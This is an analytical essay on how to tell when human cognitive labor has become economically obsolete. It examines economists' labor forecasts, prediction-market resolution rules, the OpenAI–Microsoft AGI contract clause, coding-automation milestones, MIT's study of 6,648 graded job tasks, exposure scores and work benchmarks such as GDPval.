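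If these forecasts are even roughly right, the date of AGI is a poor guide to when human cognitive labor becomes economically obsolete. A panel could vote in 2031 that machines outperform professionals in every office job, and most of those professionals might still be employed in 2050. In their written explanations, the economists mention workers moving into other jobs and slow adoption, which they compare to the adoption of electricity and the personal computer. Human labor could also keep some value even if machines could do everything.

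But the forecasts could easily be wrong. According to InvestmentNews, the researchers suggested that participants may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. No economy has had machines like those in the rapid scenario, so past participation rates may be a bad guide to it. The economists were also very uncertain. When Karger and colleagues pooled their forecasts for the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance of a participation rate below 45 percent. A fall from 62 to 45 percent would remove about 46 million people from today's labor force.

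Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economists also disagreed widely about how fast AI would improve, but that explained less of the difference. A vote that AGI exists would therefore leave most of their disagreement about jobs unresolved.

Participation is also an imperfect measure of obsolescence. It counts people who are looking for work and can't find any, and it would stay high if everyone kept a job at a tenth of their former pay. The economists don't seem to expect such a pay cut. Their median forecast for household income in 2050, adjusted for inflation, is $100,000 with rapid progress and about $92,000 with slow progress. But household income can include dividends and government payments, so these forecasts don't establish how much people would earn from work.

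The three scenarios have drawn criticism since LEAP used a very similar set in 2025. They include no option for AI that stops improving, and the slow scenario already has robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes. The slow scenario's software abilities look less ambitious now than they did in 2025, but the word "slow" may still have encouraged people to treat the whole scenario as a minimum. A researcher who co-wrote the LEAP report replied, speaking for himself and not the institute, that respondents choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower.

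That is a reasonable defense of the probabilities but a weaker defense of the forecasts that depend on them. One economist might give a participation rate for a world in which AI has stalled, and another for a world in which it does half of all day-long software jobs. This affects the estimate of 10 million lost jobs, which assumes that AI displaces few workers in the slow scenario. If it would displace many, the estimate is too low.

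Each scenario also combines research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, so economists who chose the same label may have imagined quite different machines. Including robots is a particular problem for a forecast about cognitive labor. If progress is rapid, economists expect blue-collar jobs to shrink from 13 percent of the labor force to 8 percent by 2050, while the white-collar share hardly changes. Robots may therefore account for some of the 10 million lost jobs, and the survey can't separate those losses from the ones caused by software.

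## Prediction markets, contracts and the last human worker

Labor force participation also decides several questions on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money. The questions are about when AI will take a given share of human jobs, and the person who wrote them needed a rule for deciding which bets win. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with real money at stake, because for years their contract provided that each company's rights would change once AGI existed.

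### Jobs "taken by AI"

Manifold's *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?* resolves when either U-6, a broad measure of US unemployment, reaches 25 percent or US labor force participation falls by 25 percent from its 2024 level of 62.5 percent. Manifold's *In what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?* and *In what year will AI take 90% of human jobs?* have the same rules with higher percentages.

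| Share of jobs | U-6 rises to | Or participation falls to | Odds of this before 2050 | Traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 46.9% | 54% | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 31.25% | 44% | 3 |
| 90% | 90% | 6.25% | 47% | 4 |

These odds can't all be right, since AI can't take 90 percent of jobs before it takes 50 percent. With so few traders, nobody had much reason to correct them. The possible answers also run only from the 2030s to the 2090s, so someone who thinks it will never happen has nothing to bet on. Manifold's *Will AI take 50% of human jobs before 2045?* does allow a "no", and its odds of "yes" were 15 percent, compared with about 33 percent implied by the decade-by-decade question for the same period.

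The rules are more instructive than the odds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' U-6 rate counts people who are looking for work, people who want a job and last looked between four weeks and a year ago, and people who work part-time because they can't get full-time hours. Anyone who stops wanting a job, or who wants one but hasn't looked for over a year, drops out of the rate completely.

A trader raised this problem on the 2045 question, which originally relied on unemployment alone. Suppose AI takes 60 percent of jobs, and half of the people who lose them stop looking for work. The trader put the resulting unemployment rate at 30 percent. The correct figure is 43 percent, because people who stop looking no longer count as part of the labor force, but the objection is sound. The question's author responded by adding the participation rule.

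Even with both rules, the question can stay unresolved after AI has taken more than half of all jobs. Suppose there are 160 adults, of whom 100 have jobs and nobody else is looking for work, so participation is 62.5 percent. AI takes 60 of the jobs. Of the people who lost them, 30 look for new work and 30 stop wanting work, which leaves a labor force of 70. Once the second group has dropped out of the statistics, U-6 is 30/70, or 43 percent. Participation is 70/160, or 44 percent, a fall of only 30 percent from its starting level. Neither statistic has reached its 50 percent threshold, because each rule counts only some of the lost jobs and nothing adds the counts together. With this even split, the question wouldn't resolve until AI had taken two-thirds of all jobs.

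The same trader suggested a better measure, the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. In the example, the share of all adults with a job falls from 62.5 to 25 percent, a drop of exactly 60 percent, whether or not the people without jobs are still looking for work. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of retirement and college.

Working hours cause a different problem. Under the fine print, a fall in the working week from 40 hours to 20 shouldn't change the result. So if everybody chose to work half as much, employers would buy half as much human labor and the result wouldn't reflect the drop. But if employers imposed the shorter week on people who wanted 40 hours, U-6 would count all of them and rise close to 100 percent. The first rule would then require a "yes", which the fine print forbids.

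The rules also don't require AI to have caused the losses. On Manifold's *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, one user objected that bad economic policy could produce the same outcome. Another replied that unemployment reached only 25 percent in the Great Depression, so nothing but AI could explain 50 percent. That is a fair defense of the 50 percent question, but a second Great Depression could settle the 25 percent question without any AI. The statistics could also fail to show that human cognitive labor had become obsolete. If software did all the cognitive work and displaced workers such as lawyers retrained for manual jobs such as roofing, both statistics could stay close to where they are now.

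The question that prompted this exchange also contains an arithmetic mistake. It requires participation to drop by 50 percent from 62.5 percent, which would leave 31.25 percent, but it gives the result as 46.9 percent. That figure matches a 25 percent drop, so the author probably carried it over from a version that used 25 percent. The difference could easily matter, since the economists that Karger and colleagues surveyed saw a real chance of participation below 45 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. At 44 percent, the answer would be "yes" under the stated figure but "no" under the stated percentage drop. Manifold also had a version with the same title and the correct figure, but it ended without a result because its author decided that the phrasing was unclear. The replacement gives no participation figure, so traders have to calculate it themselves.

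Questions that run to 2100 also depend on a government publishing the same statistics until then. People can overlook this even in short bets. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* is a forum post about a bet on US unemployment in 2027. In it, the two parties admit that they never discussed what to do if their source, a Federal Reserve database, stopped reporting the rate. One suggested switching to a similar source. The other expected to pick an arbiter or call off the bet if the reporting stopped for political reasons.

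### Letting institutions say it

Manifold's *Will major institutions call human labor “uncompetitive” vs AI in some domain* relies on institutional reports rather than employment statistics. It resolves "yes" if at least two major international organizations, such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, publish qualifying reports by the end of 2040. The reports must state that AI is generally better or cheaper than people at most tasks in at least one major sector, describe human labor there in terms such as "largely obsolete", and attribute this to what AI can do.

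This rule deals with two weaknesses of the unemployment questions. A recession can't trigger it, because the reports have to name AI as the cause. It can also detect obsolescence in customer service even if the people who used to answer the phones have found other work and national unemployment is still 4 percent.

But the rule measures what institutions are willing to publish. An organization whose member governments worry about unemployment might write "under pressure" instead of "obsolete", and the question would resolve "no" because of that wording. The phrase "more effective and/or cheaper" could cause the opposite error. AI that wrote better financial analysis than people at ten times the price would satisfy the first condition, and a careless report might say whatever else the question requires for a "yes". Like the vote of LEAP's panel, the rule relies on judgment instead of measurement,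 but here the institutions don't know that they are deciding the question.

Four traders had put the odds at 73 percent. That is consistent with the much lower odds on mass job losses, because one sector is enough for the 73 percent forecast to come true.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI first defined AGI in its 2018 charter, a statement of purpose, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition took on a legal role in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that their contract from that year used almost the same wording as the charter. The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

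According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the clause meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI, a phrase from a mission statement, was so vague that the two companies could have ended up in court over it.

The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a later agreement from 2023, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition added to the charter's wording. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

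Accountants can check a profit far more easily than anyone can check "most economically valuable work", although the reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, which still leaves room for argument. But profit can be wrong in both directions as a sign that human labor is obsolete. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, gives a net income of $133.7 billion for the year to June 2026. A company full of human employees therefore earned more in one year than OpenAI's systems would have had to earn in total, and a company can make that much by selling tools that help people work. On the other hand, if five companies sold equally good machine translators and competed until the price barely covered computing costs, every human translator could be out of work while none of the five made much profit.

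In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The announcement tied several terms to that verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
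- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

The last of these made the definition much less dangerous to Microsoft, which would no longer lose access to the models on the day AGI arrived. But OpenAI still stood to gain financially from an early verdict, and Microsoft from a late one. A panel is a sensible way to settle a dispute between parties with opposite interests, provided both trust it. The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem* noted that neither company had explained how they would choose the experts, and the announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply.

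The arrangement lasted six months. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved hadn't changed. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. It will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft published the same terms, and neither announcement mentions AGI.

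Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. After seven years and several versions of the test, the two companies, which had the most money at stake, agreed to end the main payments and licenses on fixed dates. Microsoft's annual report also describes continuing revenue payments with no AGI condition. The companies published only a summary of the contract, so some smaller provision could still refer to AGI.

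### One person short of full automation

A test can also fail by being too strict. In Manifold's market *Will AI automate all remote jobs*, traders bet on whether this will happen by January 1, 2027, excluding jobs that legally require a human. The market resolves "no" if any of the remaining jobs still needs human involvement, so one remote bookkeeper who is still needed would be enough for a "no." In mid-2025, traders put the odds of "yes" at 6 percent.

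The difficulty applies to any definition that requires the number of human workers to reach zero. Self-driving taxis rely on remote staff who can help when a car gets stuck. If the cars improved until one person could look after every taxi in the country, the service would still not be fully automated under such a definition, even though nearly all the drivers' work would be gone.

That last person may also stay for a long time. Suppose a translation agency with $10 million in annual revenue has replaced all its staff with machines except one editor, who costs $80,000 a year. She catches errors that would otherwise lose the agency 2 percent of its revenue, so she is worth $200,000 a year. Over a few years the machines improve, and the errors she catches would lose the agency only 0.2 percent. But cheap translation has also brought in more clients, and revenue has grown to $100 million. She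 is still worth $200,000 a year, so the agency has the same reason to keep paying her.

Companies may also keep people for reasons unrelated to output. The law might require a human chief executive even if software made all the decisions. The Manifold question excludes legally required jobs, which handles that case but not the editor's.

Economic obsolescence has the same weakness if it literally means that nobody pays for the work. The date when the last editor leaves depends on one unusual person, so it is very weak evidence of when the other editors lost their jobs.

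### Choosing between the engineers and the AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an Automated Coder as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone can be met while all the engineers still work there. It is what the newsletter Planned Obsolescence calls parity, applied to one kind of work at one company.

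Nobody expects a company to actually face this choice, so the group has to infer the answer from other measurements. Its preferred one is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. In a simple version of the group's model, the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now *u*, the doubling time is *d* months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

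*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In mid-2026, one of the group's forecasters estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes slightly more than four doublings, or about 21 months, putting the milestone around spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 on average, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A study by the testing organization METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. The bottom of that range gives a wait of 44 months, until 2030. The two figures are probably biased in opposite directions. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and METR thinks its own figure is too low because people who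 expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027; at 60 percent, it would arrive in early 2028. Using estimates from another, more cautious forecaster in the group, the full model gives a 70 percent chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and a nearly 90 percent chance by January 2035. That forecaster lowers these to 60 and 80 percent to allow for what the model leaves out.

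All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. Their dates are much earlier than LEAP's median of 2050, but they are for a far narrower event. An Automated Coder doesn't have to do accounting or law, or make any engineers redundant.

### What the engineers add

This example illustrates the last point with invented numbers. The table gives the monthly value of a lab's code, in millions of dollars, after the lab has paid for its AI. The engineers cost the lab $40 million a month, made up of $30 million in wages and $10 million in overhead.

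| Stage | Engineers alone | AI alone | Both together | Added by the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Automated Coder | 100 | 60 | 200 | 140 |
| Automated Coder | 100 | 150 | 400 | 250 |
| Some years later | 100 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 30 |
| Stricter test met | 100 | 3,000 | 3,005 | 5 |

The second row meets the milestone, because the lab would rather lose its engineers than its AI. The AI alone produces $150 million and the engineers alone produce $100 million. But the lab can keep both, which raises output from $150 million to $400 million. The engineers add $250 million and cost $40 million, so they are worth more than they were before the AI reached this level. The lab might well hire more of them and raise their pay.

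The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that this gap could be large. At the milestone, AI alone only has to match the engineers alone. If uplift is then about 20, engineers and AI together do 20 times as much coding as the engineers alone. Taken literally, these figures imply that a lab that fired its engineers would lose about 95 percent of its coding output. This could happen if AI did most of the work very quickly but was still slow at a few tasks that delayed everything else.

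By the third row the engineers add less than they cost. At their current pay, the lab would let them go, but it would gain from keeping them if they accepted less than $20 million in total wages. Whether this counts as obsolescence depends on what they could earn elsewhere. In the last row they add $5 million and need $10 million of overhead, so the lab wouldn't keep them even if they worked for free.

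That suggests testing whether a firm that already has AI would pay nothing for an added human, which is a stricter test than the Automated Coder. But a lab with 5,000 engineers might pay nothing for one more while depending heavily on the ones it has. The test should therefore be what a firm that employs nobody for the work would pay for the first person. The firm should also be able to choose that person, since an average engineer may be useless to it long before the best one is.

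Stated like this, the test brings back the last-human problem, because a lab would fail it if even one exceptional engineer were still worth a salary. It would help to add a tolerance, such as requiring that firms free to hire anyone spend less than 0.1 percent of their coding budget on people. The number is arbitrary, but it would stop a single engineer from deciding the result. This test could also be checked against real budget records, whereas the Automated Coder depends on a choice that no lab will ever make.

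Even then, a result for one kind of work at one company wouldn't show that human cognitive labor in general was obsolete. Engineers the leading lab wouldn't hire even if they worked for free might still be worth hiring at a hospital or a bank, especially if the best AI was too expensive for those employers or the lab kept it for its own use.

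## Thousands of job tasks graded by workers

Finding out whether machines can do cognitive work in general requires testing them on far more than coding at one company. Researchers at FutureTech, a group at MIT, have run what they believe is the broadest such test. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI's answers to 6,648 job tasks and judged about 60 percent of the answers good enough to use without changes. This result doesn't show that AI can do 60 percent of cognitive work, and the reasons are useful to anyone who wants to measure the actual share.

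### From a job database to 60,000 grades

The team started with all 18,786 tasks in version 29.2 of the O\*NET database. It had GPT-4 estimate which of them a text-only language model could speed up by at least 10 percent, and kept those 11,768 tasks (63 percent). For each task, GPT-5 wrote six "instances", realistic scenarios of up to about 150 words. GPT-5 also checked that an answer needed only text, that the scenario contained all the necessary information, and that it represented a meaningful part of the task. The team dropped 232 tasks because too few of their instances passed these checks. The published results cover 6,648 of the remaining tasks and 12,078 instances.

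In one instance for waiters, the payment system is down and a table of five needs three handwritten checks that account for half-price appetizers, different tax rates for food and alcohol, and a gift card. One model charged $6 on each of two checks for half a plate of calamari, which should have been $3 after the discount. In another instance, a hotel manager has to plan a weekend's shifts after two housekeepers call out and the linen delivery is late.

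Each instance went to five of 41 language models, with instructions to answer in at most 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation then graded all five answers, without being told that AI had written them. Grades ran from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see the answer. A grade of 1 to 3 meant someone would have to redo most or all of it, and 4 to 6 meant it was useful after editing. A 7 meant it was usable without edits but only minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The team threw out and replaced about 43 percent of the data it first collected, because of failed attention checks, contradictory answers and similar problems, and ended up with 60,845 grades.

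Across all models and tasks, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, 49.7 percent scored at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9.

These percentages are hard to interpret because models wrote all the answers, so the study has no human score for comparison. People wouldn't get 100 percent either, since some of their work needs editing and a fair amount of it must be worse than the average worker's. If ordinary professionals would have scored 8 or more on, say, 65 percent of these instances, the models' 49.7 percent is closer to human performance than it looks.

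### Success hardly depends on length

The team also asked the graders how long each instance would take a person, and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β log₁₀ *T*))

Here *T* is the number of minutes the work would take a person, α sets the height of the curve, and β sets how steeply success changes with the length of the work. When success means a grade of at least 7, α is 1.02 and β is −0.27. The success rate is then 63 percent for work that takes a person one hour, 57 percent for ten hours, and 50 percent for a hundred.

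That decline is gentle compared with the one on the software and research tasks of the testing organization METR, where the same kind of curve has a β of −1.08, four times as steep. With that slope, a model that succeeded on 63 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on only 37 percent of ten-hour ones. When the curve is steep, models go quickly from failing to succeeding at work of a given length, which Mertens and colleagues call a crashing wave. They call their own result a rising tide because success improves gradually at every length.

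They suspect the difference comes from the kind of task, since METR's tasks often have one right answer, such as finding a particular bug. The limit on answer length may also matter. One task that would take a person a week is to design a nine-month program for training future supervisors at a manufacturer, and anyone who spent a week on it would presumably write more than 700 words. The team thinks the limit, if it mattered, would have hurt the models on long tasks, and notes that 84 percent of answers had fewer than 600 words. But a short answer also gives a model fewer chances to make mistakes, so the limit could have flattened the curve by making long tasks easier.

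The flat curve also explains why the same trend can sound either moderate or astonishing. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. But the length of task that models could complete at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or more than twentyfold a year. Raising a nearly flat curve slightly moves the point where it crosses 60 percent far to the right, toward longer tasks. The team prefers to measure progress by success rate, which seems right for judging obsolescence.

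### The projection for 2030

To project success rates, the team uses the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In its data, each year of progress multiplied the odds by about 1.5. For a task of median length, the best models of mid-2024 had a 57 percent chance of success, or odds of 1.3. At that rate, the odds would grow about tenfold by early 2030, to 13, which is a 93 percent chance. The projected chance is higher for short tasks and lower for long ones, with a range of 88 to 97 percent for most tasks. If the work must be at least as good as an average worker's, the range is 85 to 96 percent, and if it must be better, 78 to 91 percent.

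The projection assumes that progress continues at the pace of those six quarters and that the slope stays the same. The constant slope has some support, since the 2025 models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. The team calls its figures an upper bound because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling and better algorithms may become harder to find. But six quarters of data can't rule out that progress will speed up, so "upper bound" seems too strong.

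The projection is also least reliable near 100 percent, where the threshold for full automation would be. At the estimated pace, going from 90 to 95 percent success takes slightly less than two years, and going from 95 to 99 percent takes another four. Choosing a threshold of 99 percent instead of 90 delays the forecast date by almost six years. Grading errors matter more near 100 percent too, because if graders reject one in 20 good answers, even a flawless machine can't score above 95 percent.

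The tested models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so in December 2026 even the newest, such as GPT-5, are 16 months old. The 60 percent average also includes much weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. If the trend has continued, the best models of late 2026 would succeed about 80 percent of the time on a task of median length, but that figure is an extrapolation.

### What 100 percent would leave out

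Suppose we wanted to turn results like these into the share of cognitive labor that machines can do. We could calculate

Share automated = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where *p* is the machines' success rate on each task, *w* is the task's weight, and the weights of all *n* cognitive tasks add up to 1. The study estimates *p* for some of the tasks. It provides no weights, and its list is incomplete.

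The filter removed 7,018 tasks on which GPT-4 rated a language model as little help, so the study measures how well AI does only on tasks where it seemed likely to be useful. If we count the removed tasks as failures, the projected 88 to 97 percent falls to 55 to 61 percent of all O\*NET tasks.

That figure is too low as an estimate for cognitive labor because many of the removed tasks are physical and shouldn't count, though some are cognitive. The instructions told GPT-4 to give the lowest rating to tasks that need significant in-person interaction, or expertise that is hard to put into words. Interpreting at a hospital bedside or calming an angry client might well have been removed for those reasons. To correct the estimate, someone would have to separate the physical tasks among the 7,018 from the cognitive ones that a text-only model can't do. Mertens and colleagues describe their result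 as one about text-centered tasks and don't claim to cover all human work.

Passing an instance can also be much easier than doing the task. For the O\*NET task "train people in computer system use", the model had to design a training session, including a quiz and a plan for handling resistant users. It could pass by writing a good plan, but somebody would still have to run the session. In the hotel example, the scenario includes the late linen and the two absent housekeepers, which a real manager would have to find out about. The team acknowledges that supplying a model with such information may be difficult or costly. The team also doesn't assess whether using the model would be economically worthwhile.

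### Three ways to weight a task

The choice of weights can change the answer even when nobody disputes what the machines can do. Take an invented occupation with three tasks, and look at 100 hours of its work:

| Task | Hours | Hourly pay | Wages | Machine succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting translations | 40 | $20 | $800 | Yes |
| Answering clients' routine questions | 10 | $20 | $200 | Yes |
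| Certifying legal translations | 50 | $60 | $3,000 | No |

Machines can do two of the three tasks, or 67 percent. Those tasks take up 50 percent of the 100 hours and account for $1,000 of the $4,000 wage bill, or 25 percent.

Counting tasks is the weakest of these measures, because the count changes whenever someone splits a task in two. Hours show how much human time machines could free up. The wage bill is the most relevant to when people will stop paying for human cognitive labor, because it shows how much of employers' current spending on human work goes to tasks machines could do.

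Pay records usually show what a person earns, not how much of that pay is for each task. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, values a task at the average hourly wage of the workers who do it. In the example, that average is $40 an hour for every task, so the automated share of the wage bill is calculated as 50 percent, the same as the share of hours. This overstates the share, because the machines have taken the lower-paid half of the work. A better estimate would need payroll data that separates junior from senior staff, along with records of how each group spends its time.

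### Why the list needs a base year

Suppose the machines do take over the drafting and the routine questions. A year later, a statistician surveys the translators again and finds that they spend all their time certifying. If she updates the weights, the automated tasks get a weight of zero because they take up no human hours. The share automated falls from 50 percent to zero, although the machines are doing more work than before.

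Updating the wages causes a similar problem. Suppose translators who used to write drafts start competing for certification work, and its pay drops from $60 to $30 an hour. The wage bill in the table then falls to $2,500, and the automated share rises from 25 to 40 percent even though the machines haven't improved.

Fixing the weights at a base year solves both problems. With 2025 weights, the share stays at 50 percent of hours, or 25 percent of wages, until machines can certify translations, and then rises to 100 percent. A forecasting question could specify O\*NET 29.2 and a table of hours and wages from a particular year, and exclude later revisions.

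But a fixed list leaves out the new work that AI is already creating. The economic model behind Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* has a separate category for new tasks created by AI, alongside tasks that AI automates, augments or leaves unchanged. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees had turned to the new work of monitoring the agents and building tools to see what they were doing, which the report calls "meta-work". An AI company isn't a typical employer, but other employers may see similar changes later.

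If translators spent all day supervising translation agents, machines could do 100 percent of the 2025 task list while every translator still had a well-paid job. So we should track the fixed share alongside how much employers currently spend on human cognitive work of any kind, including tasks that weren't on the list. If the fixed share reached 100 percent but this spending stayed high, people would have moved on to new work. If the spending also fell to almost nothing, the case that human cognitive labor was obsolete would be much stronger.

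### Twenty tasks in a row

Even with good weights, an average success rate can overstate how much work machines can finish alone, because employers often need a whole set of tasks done correctly. Suppose a project has 20 tasks and a machine succeeds at each one 97 percent of the time, the top of the range projected for 2030. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the project without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. At 88 percent, the bottom of the range, the chance is 8 percent. To complete nine projects in ten without a mistake, the machine would need to succeed at each task about 99.5 percent of the time.

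Failures may not be independent, so the same success rate per task is compatible with finishing anywhere from 40 to 97 percent of projects without a mistake. The share would be 97 percent if the failures all occurred together in a few difficult projects, and 40 percent if they were spread out so that no project had more than one.

Checking can help a lot. If every failure is reliably caught and the machine gets one more try with the same chance of success, it completes 99.9 percent of tasks and 98 percent of projects. But a person doing the checking may need to read all 20 results to find the bad one. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A machine that does 97 percent of tasks correctly could therefore leave people with much more than 3 percent of the work.

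In the MIT data, errors may compound less than this arithmetic suggests. If each hour of work carried an independent risk of failure, a 63 percent success rate on one-hour tasks would imply about 1 percent on ten-hour tasks, but the fitted rate is 57 percent. Mertens and colleagues model a task as a chain of critical steps, where the AI fails if it makes a fatal error before the end of the chain. In that model, a flat curve can mean that longer tasks contain only slightly more critical steps, perhaps because much of the extra time goes into work where a slip isn't fatal. This is plausible, but graders saw a single short answer to each instance, and no answer had to build on the AI's earlier work. Tests on whole paid projects are better evidence of how errors compound.

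### Exposure scores and usage data

People often mistake two other kinds of data, also given as percentages of tasks, for measures of replacement. The first is the exposure score, and later work has most often used the version that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. As Anthropic explains in a report on AI's labor market impacts, a task gets a 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, a 0.5 if that would take additional software, and a 0 otherwise. Averaged over tasks and workers, the score is 94 percent for computer and mathematical occupations and 90 percent for office and administrative ones.

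An occupation could score 100 percent without losing any jobs if demand for its work grew as fast as its workers' output. The score also stops rising too early to show when human labor has become obsolete, because a task gets a 1 whether AI halves the time it takes or does the whole task.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built a score from abilities instead of tasks. They estimated how closely applications of AI, such as translation or image recognition, relate to the human abilities that O\*NET lists, and how important those abilities are in each occupation. Their score is useful for ranking occupations by exposure, but a ranking doesn't show how many workers AI has replaced, because some occupation will always be at the top.

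Usage data at least record actual use. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and traffic from businesses that build Claude into their software, then matches both to O\*NET tasks. It combines these data with Eloundou's scores to calculate "observed exposure". A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Fully automated use gets full weight, and use in which a person works with Claude gets half. Anthropic then averages across tasks, weighting each by the time workers spend on it. Observed exposure was 33 percent for computer and mathematical occupations, compared with theoretical exposure of 94 percent.

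Anthropic (2026) came a little closer to measuring an automation rate in the January 2026 edition of the Index, where it weighted each occupation's tasks by their importance and by how often Claude succeeded at them. But Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded, which is much weaker evidence than a grade from an experienced worker.

The latest edition, from June 2026, adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own (Anthropic, 2026). Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure and lower than the theoretical score. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents weren't a representative group, since about 30 percent had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers, and only 12 percent were women.

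| Measure | What it records | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIT success rate | Whether a worker would accept a short answer | AI passes every text-based instance |
| Eloundou's score | Whether AI could halve the time | AI could make people at least twice as fast at everything |
| Observed exposure | Whether people use Claude for the task at work | Every task shows up in automated use |
| Survey of Claude users | What users think AI could do alone | Users think AI could do their whole job |

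Observed exposure could reach 100 percent long before human work lost its value, because a task counts once it has enough traffic. If a few agencies automated every translation task and thousands of others automated none, the occupation could still be fully covered. In the March edition of the Index, Anthropic also reports that 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, barely changed since November 2025. That figure can't fall because it is cumulative, so a task that people tried once and gave up on still counts.

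Human translators could also become obsolete while observed exposure stays well below 100 percent. A task that scored zero in 2023 can't count, however often people now give it to Claude, and customers who switch to another company's AI disappear from the data. Some tasks would also disappear if nobody hired human translators, such as training other translators, which O\*NET lists as part of the job.

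## Benchmarks built from paid work

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 grade AI on whole pieces of professional work, and their results seem to support opposite conclusions about whether human cognitive labor is nearly obsolete. GPT-5.5 matched or beat a human professional in 85 percent of comparisons on OpenAI's GDPval, but in 6 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built with the data company Scale AI.

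### Tasks written by experts

*GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals wrote at least 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had produced. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The task comes with a price spreadsheet, but the manager has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online.

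The graders are professionals from the same field. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks* reports that they compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better than, as good as, or worse than the other. The "win or tie" score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is at least as good.

An AI exactly as good as the experts would score much less than 100 percent. If two equally good accountants did every task and the graders called 14 percent of the comparisons ties, each accountant would win 43 percent and have a win-or-tie score of 57 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that the AI never lost to an expert.

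When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score, 47.6 percent on the 220 tasks OpenAI made public, slightly below that level. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a top score of 74 percent for February 2026 (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

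### Projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Half of them cost $200 or less, but a few large ones raise the average to about $600. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover the client supplied.

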